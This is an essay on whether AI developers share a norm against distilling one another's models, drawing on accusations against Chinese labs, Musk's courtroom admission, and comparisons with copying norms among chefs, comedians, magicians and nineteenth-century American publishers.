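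The American government's most detailed accusation is a joint advisory issued in September by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Unlike Anthropic's list of seven, it includes StepFun and omits Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies say the six companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. They also dispute DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training a model, because it leaves out what the distilled data would have cost to produce.

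Part of the advisory cannot be right as written. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out in January 2025. DeepSeek could have used the two models for later versions of V3, but only after the period the agencies give.

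The accusers also have an interest in the matter. Anthropic supports export controls on advanced chips, and argued in February that the controls seem ineffective only because so much of China's progress comes from distillation. It has published totals and descriptions, but outsiders cannot inspect the logs behind them. For this reason, news outlets have been somewhat cautious about presenting the claims as fact. ThePrint reported that the Alibaba campaign was "allegedly" aimed at extracting Claude's capabilities. The advisory carries the authority of three agencies, though some of their information may have come from the companies.

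Even with these reservations, the evidence that Chinese developers used false accounts on a large scale is fairly strong. Several American companies and the US government have reported the same pattern, and Anthropic's account is specific enough that an innocent company could dispute the details. Request counts are much weaker evidence that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, because they don't measure how much the companies' models improved.

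### How the accused have replied

PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns* reports that the Chinese embassy rejected the White House's April memorandum as "pure slander". When TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the accusation or answered requests for comment.

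DeepSeek responded in 2025 to an older suspicion that it had trained on OpenAI's outputs. In material published with the journal version of its R1 paper, it said it had not deliberately trained the underlying base model on them, but that the web pages it gathered contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This denial of intent relies on the distinction between deliberate collection and stray web text, which any workable norm based on permission would also need. The denial does not cover the false accounts that Anthropic described a year later.

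### Musk's testimony

The clearest admission of distillation so far has come from an American company. In April 2026 Elon Musk testified in federal court in California in his lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a non-profit to a commercial organisation. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether Musk's company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Musk replied that AI companies generally do this. Savitt asked whether that meant yes, and Musk said, "Partly."

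Savitt then asked whether xAI had used OpenAI's technology in any way. Musk answered that it was "standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI". By WIRED's transcript, Musk had just defined distillation as using one AI model to train another, so his "partly" can hardly refer to testing alone. The word "validate" by itself could mean only testing a finished model against a rival's, which is not distillation. Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney, grilled on AI profits* (2026) reported without qualification that xAI had used OpenAI to train its own models, while WIRED wrote that Musk "seemed to indicate" that it may have done so.

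Musk had a motive to describe the practice as universal, since xAI looks less at fault if everyone does it, and he could not know in detail how competitors train their models. But TechCrunch's report, *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models*, says that tech workers already widely assumed American companies distilled one another's models to avoid falling behind. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the Olmo models, writes in the Interconnects essay that most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have very likely distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some degree.

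A norm can exist even if many people break it. Most drivers sometimes exceed the speed limit, but people still get angry at one who races past a school. The test of a norm against distillation is therefore how other developers treat a company that distils. Savitt evidently expected the admission to embarrass Musk, and The Next Web's *Musk's case against OpenAI lands roughly in its first week* counted it among the most awkward moments of the testimony. But much of the awkwardness came from Musk's having trained on the products of a company he was accusing of betraying its mission. A lawyer can exploit that inconsistency even if the judge and jury have no view about distillation.

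There is little sign that other developers punished xAI. OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked about the testimony. Anthropic has agreed to a partnership that gives it computing capacity from SpaceX, which xAI is part of. If developers took the permission version of the norm seriously, they would probably be more wary of a company that admitted to distilling, as academics are of a known plagiarist.

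American developers sometimes block each other's access to their models. In August 2025 Anthropic blocked OpenAI's access to its Claude coding models, alleging a breach of its terms, and it later stopped xAI from using its models for coding. WIRED presents both decisions as signs of fiercer competition and does not say that either company had distilled Claude. In both cases Anthropic felt wronged and acted on its own behalf. A supplier can enforce a contract this way without developers sharing a view about what is right.

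The testimony is therefore strong evidence against the permission version, at least as a rule among American companies. It does not bear on the access version, because Musk did not say how xAI had obtained the outputs, and nobody in the reports of the trial accused xAI of using false accounts.

### Free reuse with credit

Developers of open-weight models have a rival custom that anyone may learn from a model but should credit the source. DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT software licence and stated that users could distil it to train other models. The licence requires people who copy the model to keep DeepSeek's copyright notice. It places no conditions on training a model on R1's answers alone, so any duty to credit DeepSeek in that case comes from custom.

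Meta has moved towards the same position with its Llama models. The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 prohibited using the models' outputs to improve any other large language model. With Llama 3.1, in July 2024, Meta began to allow it, on condition that anyone who distributes the resulting model puts "Llama" at the beginning of its name. DeepSeek built two of its small R1 students on Llama models and called them DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. These names identify both the teacher and the starting model, although Meta's licence requires "Llama" to come first.

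Open-weight developers have punished people for failing to credit the models they copied. In 2024 a small team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model for interpreting images, without disclosing how closely it matched one from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. Other developers noticed the resemblance and criticised the team publicly, and its members apologised and withdrew Llama3-V. The team had copied the model itself, not just its outputs, so this was not distillation. But the original was already free to download, and developers were angry mostly about the missing acknowledgement.

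Lambert's defence of distillation comes from this community. In Interconnects, Lambert writes openly that the Olmo models are distilled from a mixture of open and closed models, and calls the use of closed models a grey area. Open-source researchers used to worry about losing access to commercial APIs, but Lambert knew of only one prominent case of a developer restricting corporate accounts before the recent measures against Chinese companies. Lambert mainly fears that Congress will respond to a few abusive companies with rules that make Chinese open-weight models too risky to use in the United States. Academics and small companies depend on those models, and Lambert estimates that American replacements would take at least six months to build and establish.

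Under the custom of free reuse, a developer can give away only its own model. DeepSeek can let anyone distil R1, but it can't consent to the distillation of Claude on Anthropic's behalf. Lambert accepts a similar limit, writing that nobody should be able to extract information that a developer did not mean to reveal, such as reasoning traces. The Chinese campaigns would also break the custom's expectation of credit, because a company that collects Claude's answers under false names can't credit Claude without exposing itself.

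### Which version has a following

How people respond to an accusation can suggest which rules they accept. Musk and Lambert both acknowledged training on closed models and called it normal. Nobody in these disputes has defended opening thousands of accounts under false names. The embassy denied the accusation, the companies at first kept silent, and Lambert, who defends most distillation, calls this conduct abuse. The companies may have kept silent because false accounts can bring legal trouble, not out of shame, but the responses to the two practices still differ strikingly.

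The version of the norm that requires permission is supported mainly by the companies that sell frontier models, and each of them cares mostly about its own outputs. xAI is the clearest example, because it forbids its customers to do what Musk admitted it had done to OpenAI. Start-ups, universities and open-weight developers mostly don't accept the rule for closed models, and they have little reason to enforce it against one another.

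The access version of the norm has much broader support in the United States. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have reportedly begun to share information about Chinese distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, and Sokhansanj and Lambert, who both oppose wider restrictions, also condemn the deception. This is the closest American developers come to a shared norm. It is still weak, because sharing information helps each company defend itself but the distiller loses only its accounts, and American companies still build products with the accused developers' models.

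The support does not seem to extend to the accused Chinese developers, and the rule may be part of the reason. An American start-up that wants to distil Claude can open an account in its own name and break only the permission version. A company in Beijing cannot buy commercial access to Claude, so it breaks the access version even if it uses Claude only for help with its own code. Its managers could easily see the rule as an extension of American export policy rather than a standard of fair dealing between competitors. They would probably find it easier to accept a rule against lying to a supplier willing to sell to them.

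The safeguard version of the norm has advocates but is hardly practiced. As early as February, Anthropic complained that illicitly distilled models lacked safeguards. But both Anthropic and the government have singled out companies for how they obtained outputs, and no developer appears to have been shunned simply for releasing a distilled model with poor safeguards. The advocates also disagree about what the safeguards are for. Axios reports that Kratsios, of the White House science office, complained that distillation can remove the guardrails that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably so that its own models would learn to steer users away from those subjects.

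## How do chefs, comedians and magicians restrain copying without the law?

Chefs and comedians, like AI developers, sell something that their rivals can study and copy. A chef can eat at a competitor's restaurant and a comedian can watch a competitor perform, and in practice neither faces much legal risk for copying. Yet some trades do keep copying in check. Fauchart and von Hippel call such an arrangement norms-based intellectual property, meaning that a community grants its members exclusive rights in their creations and enforces those rights by norms alone. Their 2008 paper, *Norms-Based Intellectual Property Systems*, describes how thisworked in a small circle of French chefs.

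### What French chefs expect of one another

Michelin's inspectors look for new recipes when they award stars, and losing a star can cut a restaurant's sales by as much as half. The law does little to protect recipes, because they are rarely inventive enough to patent and copyright doesn't cover a list of ingredients or a method of cooking. Chefs could sometimes sue over trade secrets, but the ones Fauchart and von Hippel interviewed couldn't recall anyone doing so.

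The researchers interviewed ten accomplished chefs, seven of whom had Michelin stars. Three rules came up in every interview:

- A chef must not copy another chef's recipe exactly, although a creative variation is acceptable.
- A chef who learns a secret from a colleague must not pass it on without permission.
- A chef must credit the colleague who created a recipe.

Chefs' rule against copying is narrower than the permission version of a norm against distillation, because chefs may learn whatever they like from a rival's dish as long as they change it. They can't say exactly how much change is enough, but they think they can recognize a copy.

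The rule about credit gives chefs a reason to share their recipes. When they publish a recipe in a cookbook or demonstrate it on television, they tend to choose one of their best, because they expect it to bring in customers and improve their reputation. It can do that only if people know whose recipe it is. When a former employee presented a famous chef's recipes on television without naming their source, the chef wrote a letter complaining of "a rare ingratitude" and sent copies to colleagues.

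Chefs who break the rules face gossip and a loss of standing, and colleagues stop answering their questions. Losing that help matters because chefs often rely on one another for information. In the survey that followed the interviews, 90% of respondents had received at least one request for recipe information in the past year, and 28% had received six or more.

Punishment can also be fast. In March 2006 a user of eGullet, an online forum for chefs and food enthusiasts, noticed that dishes pictured on the website of Interlude, a Melbourne restaurant, looked identical to those of well-known American restaurants. Interlude's chef, Robin Wickens, had been an intern at one of them, Alinea in Chicago. Wickens took the photographs down and argued that chefs always imitate and develop what they have seen. Most of the forum disagreed, often rudely, and newspapers picked up the story. The forum's managers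 closed the discussion after five days, and by the end of the month Wickens had written to two of the American chefs to apologise. The forum acted faster than any court could have, but its members did not have to hear Wickens's side before judging him.

### Do chefs enforce the rules?

To test whether chefs act on these rules, Fauchart and von Hippel sent questionnaires to 485 chefs listed in the Michelin guide and received 94 usable replies. Each chef described the last request for information they had granted and the last they had refused, and said how they had expected each person asking to behave. The researchers checked whether chefs had expected better behaviour from the people they helped than from those they refused.

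| What the chef expected of the person asking | Responses analysed | p-value (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|
| Would not copy the recipe exactly | 61 | 0.0035 |
| Would ask permission before passing the information on | 65 | 0.063 |
| Would credit the chef as author | 72 | 0.014 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no connection. Fauchart and von Hippel describe all three results as significant, but the p-value for passing on secrets is above the usual threshold of 0.05. They also used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the direction they predicted. A two-tailed test would roughly double the p-values, but those for copying and credit would still be below 0.05.

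The survey has other weaknesses. Only 21% of the chefs returned the questionnaire, and those who feel strongly about copying may have been more likely to respond. Chefs may also have justified a refusal after the fact by deciding that the other person was untrustworthy. The researchers tried to prevent this by not mentioning norms and by scattering the relevant questions among others.

A bigger problem is that the survey measured refusals to share information, not copying. A chef who keeps a recipe from a likely copier may only be protecting the recipe. Fauchart and von Hippel reply that the refusal enforces the norm whatever the motive. That is fair, but a refusal can only deter people who need the information. Half of the chefs said that at most a quarter of their recipes would be hard for another chef to reproduce without help. A copier could therefore take many dishes without asking anyone,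 and the survey didn't measure how many chefs do this.

Giada Di Stefano, Andrew King and Gianmario Verona later ran experiments with more than 500 chefs from the Italian Michelin guide, who follow much the same rules as French chefs. *Kitchen confidential?* (2013) confirmed that norms affect whether chefs share what they know, but found that the norms do not fully replace other ways of protecting that knowledge. *Sanctioning in the Wild* (2015) examined when chefs punish a violation. The researchers interviewed 23 chefs, then collected 534 complete responses to scenarios from a larger group.

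Chefs considered the consequences before punishing a violator. *Crime and Punishment in Gourmet Cuisine Kitchens*, by Todesco, reports that they were 17.2% less inclined to punish a violator with a high reputation and 18.4% more inclined to punish one whose restaurant was nearby. Their main worry was how other chefs would react, because colleagues often see a punishment as an offence in itself. Some preferred to avoid having to punish anyone. Chefs who were more inclined than average to punish the person in the scenario were also 18.2% less willing to share knowledge with that person.

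Chefs could become furious when somebody copied a signature dish, and they were less calculating in those cases. They cared less about copied cooking techniques, which most diners and critics never notice. The chefs were responding to hypothetical cases, and people may be bolder or more timid in real life. Still, the results fit how AI developers have treated xAI, a large and well-connected company that suffered little for Musk's admission.

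### How comedians own jokes

Copyright covers jokes, but a comedian can usually copy one legally by telling it in different words. Suing is also expensive. *There's No Free Laugh (Anymore)* (Oliar and Sprigman, 2008) reports that a joke typically sold for $50 to $200, less than many copyright lawyers charged for an hour. Oliar and Sprigman found no copyright suits between rival stand-up comedians.

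They interviewed nineteen working comedians by telephone and found that comedians have their own law of property, which is stricter than copyright in several ways:

- Ownership never expires, and it covers ideas as well as wording. One comedian thought anybody could joke about having sex in a church, but that adding a priest who catches the couple would make the idea private property.
- A joke has one owner. If one comedian thinks of the premise and a friend supplies the punchline, the joke belongs to the first.
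- A comedian who buys a joke owns it completely. The writer can't perform it, and may not even be allowed to tell people who wrote it.
- If two comedians have come up with similar jokes independently, the first to tell theirs on television generally keeps it.

Oliar and Sprigman argue that the rules are crude because comedians must enforce them without investigating. Anyone who hears two comedians tell the same joke can suspect theft. If comedians often shared jokes or licensed them to one another, hearing a joke twice would not be evidence of theft, and most people would let it pass.

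Comedians are well placed to notice a stolen joke because as many as ten may perform on the same night, and they often watch one another. A comedian who recognises a stolen joke usually speaks to the suspected thief in private. Most disputes end there, with an apology or an agreement that one of them will drop the joke. Otherwise, the victim complains to other comedians and to bookers, many of whom used to be comedians. Some comedians refuse to appear on the same bill as a known thief. A few have hit one, although none of the nineteen had seen this happen.

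The interviews are good evidence of what comedians believe the rules are, but weaker evidence that the rules work, because people like to think well of their own profession and Oliar and Sprigman had no count of stolen jokes. Oliar and Sprigman also acknowledge that their interviewees may not be typical of the 3,000 or so working comedians in the United States.

### Rogan and Mencia

In February 2007 the comedian Joe Rogan finished a set at the Comedy Store in Los Angeles by insulting Carlos Mencia, who was in the audience and had a television show at the time. Mencia went on stage, and the two had a long, profane argument about whether Mencia stole jokes. Other comedians joined in, mostly on Rogan's side. By September 2008, people had watched clips of the dispute more than two million times.

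In one of the disputed jokes, the comedian asks who will build a wall on the Mexican border if not Mexicans. A recording shows Ari Shaffir telling it in March 2004. Mencia told a version in January 2006, and Shaffir said that Mencia had heard it when Shaffir opened for him. Mencia denied stealing it. D.L. Hughley and George Lopez told much the same joke later that year. The wall was in the news, so any of them could have thought of the joke independently.

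Rogan was complaining largely about jokes taken from other people. This is third-party punishment, in which group members punish a violation that did not harm them, and it can harm the punisher. By Rogan's own account, the Comedy Store banned him and his agent dropped him. Even comedians who agreed with Rogan were uneasy about a public row and thought such matters should be kept among comedians.

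Marginal Revolution's *Which comics are accused of joke theft?* (2018) quotes the sociologist Patrick Reilly, who found that comedians are most vulnerable to accusations when they "enjoy commercial success despite low peer esteem". Comedians give respected peers the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases. Mencia seems to fit Reilly's description, as a television star whom many other comedians disliked, and this may be partly why he was targeted. This doesn't make him innocent, but it means an accusation reflects what comedians think of a person as well as what the person did.

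Fame also helps protect comedians who steal jokes. Several of Oliar and Sprigman's interviewees said that punishment seldom works against a thief who is more popular than the victim, because club owners would rather have a full house. Audiences mostly don't mind the copying. Comedians accused Robin Williams of theft for years. He sent some of them cheques and stopped going to comedy clubs because of the looks other comedians gave him, but he remained one of the most successful comedians in the world.

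### Why comedians began to object to theft

Comedians did not always object to copying. In vaudeville, the variety theatre of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, they took one another's jokes freely. George Burns remembered a theatre in North Dakota that banned about a hundred jokes its audiences had already heard and put up a list of them. Visiting comedians copied the list and used the jokes at their next booking. Even in the mid-twentieth century, Milton Berle could joke about stealing material. Comedians of that period told strings of unconnected jokes on subjects such as mothers-in-law, and competed mainly on delivery. Phyllis Diller kept a file of more than 50,000 jokes, about half of them from hired writers.

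This began to change around 1960, when Mort Sahl and Lenny Bruce made comedy more personal and political. A routine about a comedian's own life and opinions is harder to steal because it sounds odd coming from somebody else, and the theft is easier to recognise. Stand-up clubs spread in the 1970s and 1980s, so comedians saw more of one another's work. Television made theft more damaging, because a thief could make a joke stale for audiences across the country in one night.

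Oliar and Sprigman use these changes to explain the norm, drawing on the economist Harold Demsetz's theory that property rights appear when their benefits come to exceed their costs. They think the norm and the new comedy encouraged each other, without claiming that either caused the other. Michael Madison responds in *Of Coase and Comics, or, The Comedy of Copyright* that they should also have considered the wider entertainment market, particularly the market for record albums.

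Strandburg (2009), in *Who's in the Club?*, raises a more basic difficulty. Television helps both the comedians who steal jokes and those who write them reach a national audience quickly, so it's not obvious that authors need more protection than they did in vaudeville. Every comedian is also both a potential thief and a potential victim. A rule against stealing stops each of them from using everyone else's jokes, so it's unclear why they would enforce it together.

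Strandburg suggests that the rule limits competition. If comedians must write their own material, fewer people can make a living at it, and those who do share a larger audience. The requirement may also keep standards high enough to draw people away from other entertainment. The norm would then serve a club of established comedians who gain from keeping others out, and a star who no longer needed the club would have little reason to obey it. Strandburg admits that this is a bit of a "Just So Story", and there is no direct evidence for it, but it does explain Rogan's interest in other people's jokes and why somebody like Williams could keep ignoring the rule. It also gives outsiders reason to be suspicious when the leading companies in any industry, including AI, agree that nobody should copy them.

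In another reply, *Custom, Comedy, and the Value of Dissent*, the law professor Jennifer Rothman argues that customs can suit the people who made them and bind others who had no say. She has warned elsewhere against treating an industry's customs as a guide to what the law should protect. Comedians' customs show how far this problem can go. Legislators left ideas out of copyright and made it expire so that later authors could build on earlier ones. Comedians' customs have neither limit. They also provide no neutral judge or appeal, and an accusation can follow someone for life. Oliar and Sprigman recognise most of these drawbacks but remain "cautiously optimistic", since comedians produce plenty of original material. That is a reasonable view of the trade as a whole, but plentiful material does little for comedians who are wrongly accused.

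### Copying by outsiders

The internet at first looked likely to strengthen the comedians' norm. Comedians could post a routine to establish when they had first performed it, and fans began to post videos comparing a suspected theft with the original. Oliar and Sprigman thought Rogan might be trying to recruit audiences to help enforce the norm, a job comedians had done alone.

But social media also let people gather large followings on Instagram or Twitter by reposting comedians' jokes. These people might never perform in a club, so comedians couldn't deter them by refusing to share a bill with them. Pham (2019), in *Standing Up for Stand-Up Comedy*, finds that the norms protect comedians from theft within the industry but otherwise "do little" to prevent it.

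Comedians have occasionally found another way to pressure such people. In early 2019 many of them urged their followers to unfollow FuckJerry, an Instagram account with millions of followers that had long reposted jokes without permission. Its founder apologised and promised to ask permission. The account made its money from advertising, so it needed a tolerable public reputation even though it needed nothing from comedians.

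Magicians' best-known norm forbids exposure, which means revealing to the public how a trick works. The law rarely helps them, because a trade secret loses protection once it is widely known and a patent has to describe the invention publicly. *Secrets Revealed*, a 2008 essay by Jacob Loshin, describes how they rely on norms instead. Magicians share many methods with one another through conventions, specialist books and private conversation, and they expect anyone who learns a method to keep it from laypeople. The main American societies of magicians condemn deliberate exposure in their code of ethics. Magicians who break the rule can expect others to shun them and stop telling them secrets.

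In November 1997 the Fox network broadcast the first of four specials in which a masked performer demonstrated famous stage illusions and then showed how they worked. Magicians protested, but Fox broadcast the other three in 1998. At the end of the last one, the performer took off the mask and revealed himself as Val Valentino, a professional magician from Las Vegas. He said that exposure would encourage magicians to invent new tricks.

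The mask suggests that Valentino took the norm seriously, at least as a threat. Magicians could shun Valentino, and many did, but they could do very little to Fox, which didn't want their secrets or their company and had found that exposure attracted large audiences. Punishing Valentino also couldn't repair the damage, because millions of people had now seen how the illusions worked, whereas a comedian who steals a joke can stop telling it. Almost every other magician supported the norm, but it failed because a single member was willing to break it and an outsider paid for the result.

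### An industry that tolerates copying

Fashion designers in the United States also have little legal protection for the cut and look of a garment, but they have not developed an effective norm against copying. American dress manufacturers once organised against copyists through the Fashion Originators' Guild, but chain stores now routinely sell cheap imitations of expensive designs. Fauchart and von Hippel suggest that these retailers don't consider themselves part of the community of high-fashion designers, and so have no reason to care what its members think of them.

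Kal Raustiala and Christopher Sprigman, who also worked on the comedian study, think designers may not need a norm. In *The Piracy Paradox* (2006), they argued that copying can increase designers' profits. People buy expensive clothes partly to stand out, so they want something new once cheap versions are everywhere. Copying makes fashions go out of date sooner and brings customers back. Tushnet (2012) summarises their later book, *The Knockoff Economy*, as saying that norms do not stop copying in fashion, but buyers' desire for new styles keeps designers innovating.

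This probably doesn't apply to AI developers. A company that uses Claude to write software loses nothing when its competitors use a similar model, and it may be glad to find a cheaper one. Fashion is more useful as evidence that uncontrolled copying doesn't always ruin an industry. AI developers may find another way to recover their costs, for instance by earning most of a model's revenue in the months before anyone can distil it.

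### What the trades have in common

Chefs allow variations on a recipe, comedians claim whole ideas, and magicians worry most about secrets being revealed to the public. But their norms work under similar conditions. Members need things from one another that they can't easily get elsewhere, they can see when someone has broken the rule, and they know who belongs to the group.

| Trade | What members need from one another | How they discover a violation | Who tends to escape |
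|---|---|---|---|
| Chefs | Information, ingredients, staff and respect | They see the dish, on the plate or in a photograph | Chefs with high reputations |
| Comedians | Recommendations, places on a bill and respect | They watch one another perform, live or online | Stars, and social media accounts outside the trade |
| Magicians | Secrets and respect | Exposure is public by its nature | Broadcasters |
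| Fashion | Retailers that copy need little from designers | The copies are on sale | Chain stores |

A norm against copying can fail even when everyone can see the copies. Fashion designers can see them in shop windows but have nothing to withhold from the shops. Magicians likewise had nothing to withhold from Fox, and comedians had little to withhold from Robin Williams, who belonged to their group but no longer depended on it. Chefs who copy cooking techniques do depend on their colleagues, but the norm is still weak there because a stolen technique is hard to spot and arouses less anger than a stolen dish.

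These conditions come from only a few cases, most of which scholars chose because a norm was already working there. Nobody has looked for trades that meet all the conditions but have no norm, so the conditions may be necessary but not sufficient. The people in these trades are also mostly individuals who take personal pride in their work and have to face one another afterwards. A company's managers answer to investors and may care less about a rival's contempt than a chef does. Nineteenth-century American publishers are a better comparison in this respect, because they were businesses competing for profit but for a time did not reprint one another's foreign books.

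## How did American publishers protect books that had no copyright?

For a century, any American could legally reprint a British novel without asking the author. The Copyright Act of 1790 protected only citizens and residents of the United States, and stated that nothing in it prohibited reprinting foreign books. Congress kept the exclusion when it revised the law in 1831 and 1870, and removed it only in 1891. *Without Copyrights* (Spoo, 2013) argues that Congress excluded foreign authors on purpose, because reprinting gave readers cheap books and American printers work.

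An American publisher that reprinted a foreign book had no legal protection against other American publishers. After one publisher had paid to typeset, print and advertise a new Dickens novel, a competitor could wait to see whether it sold and then publish a cheaper edition. The leading publishers eventually dealt with this by respecting one another's claims to foreign books, a practice known as the courtesy of the trade, or trade courtesy.

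### The first price war

In the early years, distance limited competition from rival editions, because a New York publisher was little threat to one in Philadelphia, as Safner (2023) explains in *Honor among thieves*. Once publishers began to sell across the country, they raced each other to print. In 1823 the Carey firm of Philadelphia received an early copy of Walter Scott's *Quentin Durward* and had 1,500 copies ready within 28 hours. It expected a rival edition about two days after competitors obtained a copy, and hoped to make its money before then.

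A depression in the late 1830s made competition fiercer, as did two weekly papers, *Brother Jonathan* and *New World*. They printed entire English novels in small type on enormous sheets and posted them as newspapers, which cost very little to send. To match their prices, Harper & Brothers, a New York firm that became the largest publisher in the country, sold Dickens in unbound parts for as little as six cents. Some competitors withdrew and concentrated on textbooks, which they could copyright.

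Carey set up an explicit cartel, the Philadelphia Company, but it collapsed after five years. Safner's more convincing suggestion is that a formal organisation left too little room for two publishers to strike a bargain over a particular book. Trade courtesy grew out of such bargains. Safner also suggests that the company's public register of members' titles showed outsiders which books were worth reprinting, but this can't be the whole explanation, because publishers later announced their titles in the newspapers and courtesy survived. The publisher Henry Holt, its most devoted defender, thought courtesy had developed between about 1850 and 1876.

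### How a publisher claimed a book

Only a small group of publishers observed courtesy. *Courtesy Paratexts* (Spoo, 2017) names ten houses that did so in the 1870s, in a trade that had about 400 publishers in 1859. A witness told a British royal commission that in practice only the five or six largest houses followed it.

An American publisher claimed a foreign book by announcing that it had the book "in press". Publishers settled on one newspaper for these notices, the New York *Commercial Advertiser*, so that they could check who had announced first. Other publishers then refrained from "printing on" that publisher, which meant issuing a rival edition.

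Publishers soon abused this rule by announcing any title that sounded promising, whether or not they had it. The trade then began asking for proof of investment, so to secure a claim a publisher had to buy advance sheets (early printed pages from which its own printers could set the type) or reach an agreement with the author. Either one overrode a bare announcement. Importing finished copies from London did not count. For an unknown author, an announcement was enough because the publisher was already taking a risk.

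Under the rule of association, a house that had published an author and paid for the work could also expect first refusal of the author's next book. Ticknor & Fields of Boston published Robert Browning and wanted to publish Elizabeth Barrett Browning too, but left her to the New York house that already had her. A publisher could transfer a claim to another house, for instance by selling that house the advance sheets, but nobody could claim the classics.

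None of this had legal force. When one publisher sued another in 1865 over an edition of Dickens, a federal court said that a courtesy claim could "hardly be called property at all".

### Paying for what was free

Publishers often paid for books they could have reprinted for free. Harper & Brothers paid Dickens or his English publisher for advance sheets of his novels, which it serialized in its magazines. The payments ranged from £250 for *Little Dorrit* to £2,000 for *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, with £1,000 for *A Tale of Two Cities* and £1,250 for *Great Expectations*. By Spoo's conversion, £1,000 in 1860 was worth about $113,000 in 2014. Most authors got far less. One publisher estimated in 1876 that advance sheets cost between £25 and £100 on average. Some publishers later paid royalties instead, and Holt gave Thomas Hardy 10%.

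Publishers made these payments partly out of self-interest. Advance sheets gave a publisher a few days' lead over rivals who ignored trade courtesy, and established a claim to the book that other publishers would respect if they followed the custom. A publisher that paid could also advertise an "Author's Edition" and print a letter of endorsement from the author, though the letter Rudyard Kipling supplied to an American publisher in 1890 began, "Your country takes the books of other countries without paying for them."

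Scholars disagree about how much British authors earned from American publishers. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1970 that many English writers earned more from selling advance sheets to American publishers than from royalties on their English sales. Stan Liebowitz, an economist, concluded that British authors received either nothing or less than they would have earned under copyright. Courtesy probably held payments down, since the publishers who observed it had agreed not to bid against one another. The publisher George Haven Putnam observed that an author's share goes up when two publishers want the same book.

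### From a polite letter to open retaliation

In 1870 Harper & Brothers announced that it would reprint *On Intelligence*, by the French critic Hippolyte Taine. Holt had already published several of Taine's books, and wrote to ask whether this didn't "entitle us to that if we want it". Harper was legally free to print the book, but withdrew it after this one-sentence question because it had a long list of foreign authors itself and needed Holt and other publishers to leave those authors alone.

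When two publishers both had a reasonable claim to a book, they usually reached what they called an adjustment. In 1860 Rudd & Carleton was planning to publish a book when it found that Appleton had already bought sheets of it, so it repaid Appleton's £40 and took the book over. Other publishers split a title, with one issuing it in cloth and the other in paper, or asked a third publisher to arbitrate. Safner reports that, judging by forty surviving letters from Scribner's to nine other publishers, most disputes in the 1870s ended amicably.

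When private letters failed, publishers complained in the trade press. In 1881 Harper and Scribner's both published Thomas Carlyle's *Reminiscences*. Harper said it had an arrangement with Carlyle, who had recently died, and Scribner's had sheets from his executor. Each took a full page in *The Publishers' Weekly* to accuse the other of breaking the rules. The notices publicized the quarrel but did not settle it, and both editions stayed on sale.

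The worst name one publisher could call another was "pirate". Foreign authors used it for anyone who reprinted their work without permission, but courtesy publishers reserved it for people who reprinted a book that another American house had claimed. Isaac Funk, who had reprinted the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, sued the *New York Evening Post* for accusing him of piracy. Holt testified that the trade freely used "pirate" and "thief" in the courtesy publishers' sense. The judge told the jury that if the newspaper had meant the word that way, jurors could treat the accusation as fair criticism and award only nominal damages.

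Publishers could also refuse to deal with an offender, or ask others to. In 1880 Roberts Brothers of Boston urged booksellers throughout the country not to stock a rival edition of the poet Jean Ingelow's work. Spoo counts refusal to deal among the sanctions but found no evidence that publishers regularly organised boycotts of booksellers. This sanction may therefore have mattered less than the others.

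A publisher could ruin a competitor by underselling it. When a New York publisher printed Dickens's *Hard Times* in 1854, Harper sold its own edition at half the price, and the other firm reportedly failed. In 1862 Anthony Trollope gave the sheets of *North America* to one of Harper's competitors. Harper rushed out a cheap edition that destroyed the book's American market, punishing both Trollope and the competitor.

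A publisher's last resort against a rival that broke the norm was to reprint the rival's other authors. Ticknor's house in Boston had published Tennyson since 1842, and by 1870 it had become Fields, Osgood & Co. That year, Harper accused the Boston firm of a breach of courtesy and printed an illustrated Tennyson in reprisal. Other publishers saw that the firm's claim to Tennyson no longer protected his work, and they brought out their own editions. Safner quotes the historian Donald Sheehan, who wrote that a publisher could not reclaim a lost association with an author, almost as if a copyright had expired. Harper had meant to enforce the norm, but any publisher could join in the reprinting and none had a reason to stop.

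The norm also protected the most popular authors least. In 1864 at least twelve American firms were printing Dickens without regard to courtesy. In 1867 Ticknor & Fields offered him a £200 advance, a 10% royalty and a speaking tour. He accepted, and said other American editions of his books were worthless to him. A trade journal accused him of violating courtesy, because Harper had paid for his recent novels and a Philadelphia firm had contributed to the cost. The Philadelphia firm cut its prices and went on selling Dickens for years.

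### Why courtesy declined

In the 1870s, faster presses, cheaper paper and low postage rates helped a new group of publishers sell "libraries" of cheap paperbound reprints. George Munro, who published the Seaside Library, and John W. Lovell, known as "Book-A-Day Lovell", sold huge numbers of foreign novels and largely ignored anyone's claims to them. The older publishers could not easily retaliate by taking the newcomers' authors, because the newcomers had few. Their customers wanted cheap novels and did not mind if the editions were unauthorised. Lovell advised small publishers in 1879 to "go in heartily for the 'courtesy of the trade' and—starve". Competitors called Munro a pirate, but he preferred to be known as a reformer who had broken a monopoly.

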